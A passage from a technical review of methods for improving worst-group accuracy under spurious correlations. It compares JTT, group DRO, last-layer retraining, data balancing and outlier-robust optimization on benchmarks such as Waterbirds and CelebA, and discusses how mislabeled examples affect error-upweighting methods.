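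$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this share is 72%. At $\epsilon = 0.06$ it falls to 45%, because the matching examples are so numerous that even a low error rate among them adds many errors. The measured share on Waterbirds was about 46%. The formula also depends on the network learning the background first. If the minority examples are easy to learn, they don't show up as errors.

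MultiNLI fits the assumption poorly. Most of its sentence pairs contain no negation word, so a network can't get far by relying on negation, and it makes many kinds of mistakes. The error set contained 67% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the set. JTT also closed the smallest share of the gap on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity were less than a tenth as common. The error set was thus nearly the same as the set of toxic comments, which helps explain why plain class balancing does so well on this data set.

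Low precision may not matter much. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a different detection method that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were minority examples. Rebalancing on the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run on that one data set. This is presumably because a few extra copies of an easy image do little harm, though copies of a mislabeled image may do more.

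### Do the individual errors matter?

Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The number of copies each group received mattered much more than whether the first network had misclassified those particular images. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so even images that fit the spurious correlation were useful in the error set.

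A coarser swap caused a larger, substantial drop in worst-group accuracy. It replaced the error-set images that have matching backgrounds with random matching images of either bird type. Nearly all the matching images in the error set are waterbirds, but about three quarters of a random draw would be landbirds on land, so this swap undoes the class balancing. Using the true group labels to upweight only the mismatched groups also did worse than JTT, with 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA.

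Keeping the error set fixed was also important. In one Waterbirds experiment, Liu and colleagues recomputed the set during the second run from the second network's current errors, and retuned the settings for each schedule.

| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 passes | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Every 20 passes | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 30 passes | 91.4% | 86.8% |
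| Every 50 passes | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Updating JTT's error set occasionally did no harm, but updating it frequently removed most of JTT's advantage over ERM. CVaR changes its set at every step, which may be why it performs so poorly. During CVaR training on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that fell within the worst 20% of losses varied widely and was sometimes as low as 20%. On CelebA, CVaR's worst fraction was so small that it held only 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% in JTT's error set.

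Liu and colleagues leave the question open, but a plausible explanation is that a group drops out of the set as soon as the network learns it. The group then loses its extra weight, and the network can go back to relying on the background. Group DRO avoids this because its weights accumulate.

### Group labels are still needed for validation

JTT needs no group labels for training, but someone has to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the penalty. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the gains disappeared:

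| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All six results with average tuning are below those of ERM tuned for the worst group (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker $\ell_2$ penalties and longer training, both of which reduce the effect of upweighting.

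However, fairly few labels are enough. The full validation sets have 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, and Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with subsets of them.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

About 120 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds, but 60 were not. (The paper's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, which contradicts the numbers.) If waterbirds are about as common in the validation set as in training, a sample of 60 contains about seven waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the measured accuracy for that group by about 14 points. CelebA showed no drop even at 993 images, of which perhaps nine show blond men. The repeated 81.1% suggests that tuning kept selecting the same settings.

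The Waterbirds figure is probably optimistic for real applications, because its validation set is balanced between backgrounds. If only 1.2% of the validation images showed waterbirds on land, as in the training data, finding seven would require labeling nearly 600 images.

A more basic problem is that the developer must already know about the spurious correlation to define the validation groups. JTT's training step doesn't require this knowledge, which can help when there is more than one shortcut, because a model's errors can reveal a shortcut that nobody has labeled. UrbanCars is a set of car images with two spurious attributes, and the methods have no labels for one of them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 79.5% for JTT, 73.1% for group DRO and 18.7%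 for ERM.

### Later methods that infer groups

Many later methods turn a first model's output into estimated group labels and train with group DRO or a similar method. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL, 2021) splits the data into two parts so that the relationship between an ERM model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) starts from the first model's predictions, as JTT does, and adds a loss that adjusts the distances between examples in the network's feature space. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the group-labeled validation data to estimate groups for the training data. Automatic feature reweighting refits only the last layer, with example weights computed from the first model's probabilities.

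Lokhande and colleagues point out that if the first model in these methods overfits, its poor guesses carry over into the second stage, and that each stage adds settings to tune. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) raise the same concern about overfitting. They instead use group DRO to refit the last layer on examples that the network has not trained on, with the available group labels rather than inferred ones.

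XRM deals with overfitting by training two networks on separate halves of the training data and using each one's confident mistakes on the half it has not seen. A network can't have memorized those examples, so its errors on them remain informative even after long training. XRM also needs no group labels for validation.

Ghaznavi and colleagues tried to avoid the need for group labels in validation by tuning on inferred groups. They start from an ordinary ERM model and split held-out data into two parts. From one part, they take the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class and refit the last layer on these. They use EIIL to divide the other part into inferred groups, then choose $k$ and the other settings by accuracy on the worst inferred group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.4% and 84.6% when they tuned the same method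 with true group labels.

The approach works only if the inferred groups differ in their share of minority examples. On the data sets with spurious correlations, this share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two groups inferred within each class. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, it differed by only 1 or 2 points in the classes that Ghaznavi and colleagues report, so they treat both data sets as out of scope.

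Garg and colleagues use the error set to create finer class labels. After a first round of training, they split each class into an "easy" part that the network classified correctly and a "hard" part that it got wrong. They then train the network to predict these finer labels, and can repeat the process. At test time, "easy waterbird" and "hard waterbird" both count as waterbird, but the finer label is also a clue to the image's group. After one split, the hard parts held 74% of the waterbirds on land and 82% of the landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. They tuned the method using the lowest accuracy among the inferred groups, so it needs no group labels either.

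A simpler substitute is accuracy on the worst class, which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses when group labels are unavailable. This should help most when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do. Another option is to limit how much the model can change. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) introduces MARLA, which updates the final layer along only a few directions, chosen using the probabilities that the original model gives to the correct labels.

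### How does JTT compare today?

The table combines worst-group accuracies from two comparisons published in 2026. The XRM figures come from *ProME*, and the rest come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* by Jo, Kim and colleagues. GIC is another method that infers groups.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
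|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Jo and colleagues | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |

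JTT still accounts for most of the improvement over ERM, but newer methods beat it by around 8 points on CelebA and roughly match group DRO. The top method on Waterbirds and CelebA, from Jo and colleagues, gives more weight to training examples whose features are close to those of validation examples from the minority groups of the same class, and then trains once. It doesn't use the model's errors.

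Small differences in such tables mean little, because most of the numbers come from separate papers with their own training setups. For EIIL on Waterbirds, Ghaznavi and colleagues list 77.2%, *ProME* lists 78.7%, and Garg and colleagues list 87.3%. The range of these figures is wider than the gap between JTT and group DRO.

The way a method infers groups may also matter less than it appears to. *ProME* compares four versions of its first stage that differ in how they split the Waterbirds training data and whether they use the split at all. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. Refitting the last layer on validation data, with equal weight for each true group, raised all four to between 90.3% and 91.6%.

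## Do the gains come from hard examples or from balanced data?

JTT copies training examples that a model misclassified, which also changes each class's and group's share of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced JTT's misclassified images with random ones from the same groups, worst-group accuracy barely changed. If the class and group proportions matter most, a developer who knows each example's group can set them directly and ignore the errors.

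### Balancing without using errors

Idrissi and colleagues tested four simple ways of balancing the data. They balanced either the classes or the groups, either by discarding examples until every class or group was as small as the smallest, or by sampling each class or group with equal probability. They tuned these methods and ERM for worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

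| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Classes balanced by sampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Groups balanced by discarding | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
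| Groups balanced by sampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Sampling the classes equally did 2 points better than JTT on average, and balancing the groups by discarding data came within 2 points of group DRO except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than 8 points ahead. Cutting all six MultiNLI groups to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the harm from losing so much data outweighs the benefit of removing a spurious correlation that helps with only the 7% of pairs that contain a negation word.

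Group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. The best method that trains without them was 4.3 points below group DRO. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, including 15 for group DRO and 20 for JTT.

Discarding data also made training faster and less sensitive to regularization. A pass over the data took 5 minutes when groups were balanced by discarding, 33 minutes with equal sampling, and 39 with group DRO. Without early stopping or a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, discarding lost 1.5 points, while equal sampling lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.

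When training stops early, sampling groups equally is close to discarding examples from the larger groups. In one pass over CelebA with equally likely groups, a network sees each blond man about 29 times but only 43% of the non-blond women.

### Why can discarding data help?

Discarding most of the training data can improve a classifier's accuracy on its worst group, even though classifiers usually improve with more data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers that fit all their training data. Training such a classifier with the logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin boundary, whose position depends only on the most extreme examples.

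Take a single feature, with the common class centered at $-\mu$ and the rare class at $\mu$. Let $M_n$ be the distance from the center of a class to the most extreme of its $n$ examples on the side facing the other class. With $p$ common and $m$ rare examples, the boundary is halfway between the two extremes:

$$\frac{(-\mu + M_p) + (\mu - M_m)}{2} = \frac{M_p - M_m}{2}$$

If the feature follows a bell curve, a larger sample reaches further from the center. With 10,000 common and 100 rare examples, the most extreme ones are on average 3.85 and 2.51 standard deviations from their class centers, which puts the boundary 0.67 standard deviations into the rare class's side. For $\mu = 3.5$, the classifier then gets about 0.23% of the rare class wrong. Keeping only 100 examples of each class puts the boundary at zero on average, and a boundary at zero has an error of 0.023%, ten times lower.

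The shape of the distribution is crucial. A uniform distribution has a fixed limit that both classes soon reach, so discarding data doesn't help.

When the classes are balanced but the groups aren't, the boundary tilts to use the background as well as the bird. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the large groups, so they spread furthest and supply the examples nearest the boundary. These two groups differ in both features, so the boundary that best separates them uses both. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the large groups spread far enough, the boundary approaches the one that training would produce with no minority examples.

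They also fit linear classifiers to real features, which they obtained by taking a trained network's output just before its final layer and reducing it to four dimensions. Balancing the groups by discarding data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The features had tails, unlike a uniform distribution, so the mechanism could explain part of these gains.

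It may not be a large part, though. Hill and colleagues found that a retrained final layer had not reached the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of at most 0.53.

The argument also requires linearly separable data. For inseparable data, the theory of Stromberg and colleagues predicts that weighting the loss works better than discarding examples. We can apply their formulas to the earlier example of a rare class with 20% of the data and five examples per dimension, with each class center two standard deviations from the midpoint. The error on the worse class is then 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding, barely below the 9.4% with neither.

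### Last-layer retraining

If a network relies on the background, it may have failed to learn what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *LAST LAYER RE-TRAINING IS SUFFICIENT FOR ROBUSTNESS TO SPURIOUS CORRELATIONS*, argue that it is usually the second. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only the weights:

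1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training data.
2. Remove the final layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. The output of this part is a list of numbers for each image, its features.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-out data by keeping every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new final layer to the features of this set. This is just logistic regression, with an $\ell_1$ penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
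5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

Suppose a simplified network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If the waterbird score is $1.0 \times \text{bird} + 1.5 \times \text{background}$, a gull on land scores $-0.5$ and the network calls it a landbird. If the network is then trained on balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the label, the background's weight shrinks. At a weight of 0.2, the gull scores 0.8 and the network gets it right. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks on Waterbirds, where the score for an image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background.

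To check whether ERM learns the useful features, researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then tested them on images of birds against plain gray.

| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

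Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognized birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, probably helped. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, where the top image was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom image was harder to classify. When each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new final layer could still recover the bottom image's class when the bottom images were other digits or items of clothing, but not when they were photographs of cars and trucks. When the correlation was 99%, it could recover the class of the photographs too.

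DFR roughly matched group DRO on the benchmarks while using group labels only for the validation set. Its worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher than group DRO's on Waterbirds, 3 points lower on MultiNLI and within a point on the other two. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The CivilComments results use the 16 overlapping groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
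|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) | 65.9% (82.8%) | 55.6% (92.1%) |
| DFR | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Retraining only the last layer can't fully make up for features that are weak or missing. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, and when texture and shape conflict, a standard network classifies by shape only 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on them.

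### A medical test

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions have a colored patch next to them and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means benign. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant images to get a balanced set of 240 images for retraining.

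| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch by 21 points, but lowered it by almost 17 points on benign lesions without one, which became the new worst group. Accuracy was still higher with a patch, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 points for benign ones. Since every malignant image with a patch had been edited, the new layer may have learned to recognize the editing.

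Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and DFR dropped many of the patch-only features. It kept other features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. No choice of final-layer weights can separate such a feature's response to the lesion from its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not extend to other data sets.

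### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR needs group labels for the examples it retrains on. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace them with the network's own predictions. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data, then refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example $i$ gets a weight

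$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favor poorly predicted examples, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $p = 0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as one from the same class with $p = 0.95$. The weights stay fixed during retraining, and a penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

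Like XRM, AFR uses errors on examples that the network wasn't trained on, so it doesn't have to stop the first run early as JTT does. Retraining added about 6% to ERM's training time, while JTT took three times as long as ERM.

Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, a little higher than JTT's on all but CivilComments. Tuning $\gamma$ still requires some group labels, though on Waterbirds five labeled images were nearly enough. Other formulas also worked; replacing $e^{-\gamma p}$ with focal loss's factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ gave 89.3% on Waterbirds.

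On Waterbirds, the weights nearly balance the groups. With $\gamma = 4.4$, landbirds on land have 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each of the two waterbird groups 31%. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ comes close to balancing the groups. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to balance the weights instead, worst-group accuracy rose from 82% to about 86%.

AFR shares this problem with any method that computes weights from only the label and the predictions. Such a method must give a blond man and a blond woman the same weight if the network gives them the same probabilities. Suppose the held-out data contain 1,600 blond women and 100 blond men, and the network misclassifies 80 of the women (5%) and 50 of the men (50%). If the network is equally confident in both sets of errors, the women will get more total weight than the men, even if correctly classified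 images get none.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a more flexible rule could do better by training a small neural network to choose the weights. It took the first network's predicted probabilities and the correct label as inputs, and was trained only to give each group a quarter of the total weight. It failed to do so on CelebA, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that JTT and similar methods can't balance the groups there either.

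### Does retraining help if the balance stays the same?

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) trained a network on 95% of the data and refit its last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data. Both parts had the same imbalance between groups, so the gain seemed to need another explanation. They called it a "free lunch" and left its cause as an open question.

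Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, but they found no strong evidence of it within the usual training time, or even after three times as long. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point. The features of held-out examples don't collapse, which might have given retraining an advantage.

They then varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the training data and the held-out data, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, and it did worse when the balance was worse. A last layer retrained at a given balance performed much like a whole network trained at that balance. The average correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and between 0.7 and 0.8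 on CelebA and MultiNLI.

The result also held at the benchmarks' usual proportions. Without class balancing, retraining on held-out data with the same group balance was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four data sets.

Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain from refitting the last layer to a weak baseline. Class-balanced sampling makes worst-group accuracy collapse late in training on CelebA and CivilComments, and refitting the last layer restores it. They attribute AFR's success to the balance its weights create. At $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to retraining with balanced classes.

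Equal group sizes aren't always best, however. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. In a few cases on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining beat every version of ERM by more than one standard deviation, so which examples are used may matter too.

### Is hardness itself useful?

On these benchmarks, upweighting high-loss examples seems to help mainly because those examples tend to come from rare groups and classes. If hardness itself were useful, upweighting hard examples should also help when no group is neglected. Qiu and colleagues tried AFR on CIFAR-10, which has balanced classes and no known spurious correlation. AFR's worst-class accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.6% for ERM.

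LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar compared hard and random examples more directly. They fine-tuned the last layer on a small, class-balanced subset of the held-out data, chosen either at random or by highest loss.

| Examples chosen | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| By highest loss | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |

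On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between choosing the hardest examples and choosing at random are within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, choosing the hardest examples was far worse, even though it selected more comments from the worst group. On MultiNLI, it was 7 points better. Group balance can't fully explain this pattern, and LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the highest-loss examples may be too difficult or noisy to learn from.

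Errors can also provide information that group sizes don't. Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI came from weighting groups by their loss, which measures the hardness of whole groups instead of single examples. In object detection, Shrivastava and colleagues found that OHEM did better than a sampler that fixed the share of foreground regions. Background has no group labels, so mining may have selected rare kinds of background that nobody had thought to balance.

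Balancing a few hundred held-out examples across groups and refitting the last layer on them is therefore a better first step than searching for hard examples, provided the developer knows the groups and can label that many examples. Without group labels, the examples the model gets wrong are a reasonable substitute to the extent that they come from the neglected groups.

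## What happens when the hard examples are mislabeled?

A model's errors also include examples whose recorded labels are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples come from a rare group, and that 495 of the 9,900 common examples have the wrong label. A first model gets 80 of the rare examples and 470 of the mislabeled ones wrong, and nothing else. If a second model then trains on 20 copies of each error, as in Just Train Twice (JTT), the data change as follows:

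| Examples | Original data | Error set | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 100 (1%) | 80 (15%) | 1,620 (8%) |
| Common, wrong label | 495 (5%) | 470 (85%) | 9,425 (46%) |
| Common, correct label | 9,405 (94%) | 0 | 9,405 (46%) |

The rare group grows from 1% to 8% of the data, but wrong labels grow from 5% to 46%. Among the common examples, wrong labels now slightly outnumber correct ones, so the second model may do worse on the examples the first model handled well.

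Mislabeled examples do more harm when the error set is copied more times. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the common examples has wrong labels, and the error set contains all of these but no correctly labeled common examples. Wrong labels then outnumber correct ones among the common examples once the number of copies exceeds $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 19 when $\eta$ is 5%. With the 100 copies that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds, an $\eta$ of 1% would be enough.

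Making the first model more robust to label noise doesn't keep mislabeled examples out of the error set. As Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, such a model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels. If the first model were perfect, the error set would contain only mislabeled examples.

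### Boosting and label noise

Researchers met this problem in the 1990s with AdaBoost, which raises the weight of misclassified examples before training each new classifier. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared it with single decision trees and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data. Without added noise, AdaBoost did significantly better than single trees on 17 of 33 data sets and significantly worse on none. Dietterich then mislabeled some randomly chosen examples in nine of the data sets. The table shows on how many of the nine each method did better or worse than single trees.

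| Wrong labels added | AdaBoost better | AdaBoost worse | Bagging better | Bagging worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

On one data set with 20% wrong labels, half of AdaBoost's total weight ended up on the mislabeled examples, so each counted, on average, four times as much as a correctly labeled one. Bagging probably still performed well because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some of the mislabeled ones.

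AdaBoost minimizes an exponential loss, which grows very quickly for badly misclassified examples. Later boosting algorithms used losses that grow more slowly, such as the logistic loss, partly to cope with noise. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves that this isn't enough in general. For any smooth convex loss that falls toward zero as the margin grows, and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a data set that a linear classifier can fit perfectly without the noise. Minimizing the loss with noisy labels gives a classifier that gets half the examples in that data set wrong.

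The data set has only four examples, all from the positive class. One is at $(1, 0)$, two are at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ and one is at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small number. The classifier computes a score $a x_1 + b x_2$ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ gets everything right. With the logistic loss, 10% noise and $\gamma = 0.01$, however, the loss is lowest at about $a = 2.3$ and $b = 18.8$:

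| Example | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 2.32 | Correct |
| $(0.01, -0.01)$, twice | −0.16 | Wrong |
| $(0.01, 0.05)$ | 0.96 | Correct |

The loss on the mislabeled copies of $(1,0)$ grows with $a$, which keeps $a$ near 2.3. At that value, $a$ alone gives the other three examples scores of only 0.02. Raising $b$ lowers the loss on the example at $(0.01, 0.05)$ more than it raises the loss on the two at $(0.01, -0.01)$, so the total loss is lowest when those two are misclassified. Long and Servedio show that early stopping and limiting the size of the coefficients don't prevent such failures.

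The failure depends on using a linear classifier. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) shows that boosting with the same kinds of losses learns the best possible predictor on these data, at any noise level, if it builds decision trees instead. A tree can give each point its own score, so a wrong label at one point doesn't affect the others. A neural network is also flexible, but it can memorize wrong labels. Last-layer retraining fits a linear classifier with a convex loss, so it could fail in the same way, though real features may look nothing like these four points.

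A loss that puts no extra emphasis on errors can also fail. The "unhinged" loss, $1 - m$ for a margin of $m$, has the same slope everywhere, so a misclassified example has no more influence than an easy one. Random label noise doesn't change which linear classifier with weights of limited size minimizes this loss. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a simple data set on which this classifier gets half the examples wrong even with clean labels, although another linear classifier gets them all right. Another option is a non-convex loss, which can level off for examples that are badly wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, an algorithm with such a loss, tolerated random noise.

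### Dropping the highest losses first

Methods that train on the worst fraction of losses, such as CVaR, are vulnerable to the same problem. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. $\chi^2$-DRO weights high-loss examples in proportion to how far their loss exceeds a threshold. Both methods did worse than ERM, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training. The losses they minimize fell steadily, so the instability didn't come from a failure to optimize.

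To see whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. Both robust methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made the robust methods inaccurate and unstable again but barely affected ERM.

Many of the 1,000 removed examples may be correctly labeled but describe people whose behavior was hard to predict, since even the best models in the study predict only about 69% of cases correctly. The experiment with flipped labels is better evidence that wrong labels cause the instability.

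The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), drops the highest losses before emphasizing the rest:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the minibatch and sort the losses.
2. Drop the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or $\chi^2$-DRO to the others and take a gradient step.

For example, with a batch of 1,000 and a CVaR fraction of 10%, CVaR alone would train on the 100 examples with the highest losses. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, DORO drops the top 10 and trains on the next 99, which is 10% of the remaining 990.

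DORO also comes with a guarantee. Suppose that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data are outliers of any kind, that every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean data, and that the average squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$. Then the worst group's loss on clean data is at most

$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon},\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\},$$

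where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the trimmed CVaR on the noisy training data. This says little about very small groups. On CelebA, the smallest group has about 0.8% of the data and the best $\epsilon$ was 0.5%, which makes the second term about $27\sigma$. If a model gives both classes a probability of 50% every time, each loss is 0.69, yet the bound is at least 18.

DORO improved worst-group accuracy for both methods on all three data sets. The CelebA results use 16 overlapping groups, so they aren't directly comparable with results for the usual four groups.

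| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Some of these gains are uncertain because the confidence intervals with and without DORO overlap for both methods on CivilComments, and for $\chi^2$-DRO on CelebA. DORO's effect on stability was clearer. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's average test accuracy over the course of training from 11.5 to 4.0 points, though ERM's was only 0.7.

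The main risk is that DORO drops the rare group. On CelebA, dropping 0.5% of the examples could remove more than half of the smallest group, and dropping 1% could remove all of it. Worst-group accuracy rose until $\epsilon$ reached 0.5% and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA examples are outliers, but we would also expect accuracy to fall if DORO had begun to drop useful examples.

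In the example with 10,000 training examples, the effect of dropping the 4.7% with the highest losses depends on how the 550 errors rank by loss. If the 470 mislabeled examples rank highest, exactly those are dropped. If the mislabeled and rare examples are thoroughly mixed, the dropped examples include about 68 of the 80 rare ones. Zhai and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ using validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose between models without those labels.

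### How much accuracy do wrong labels cost?

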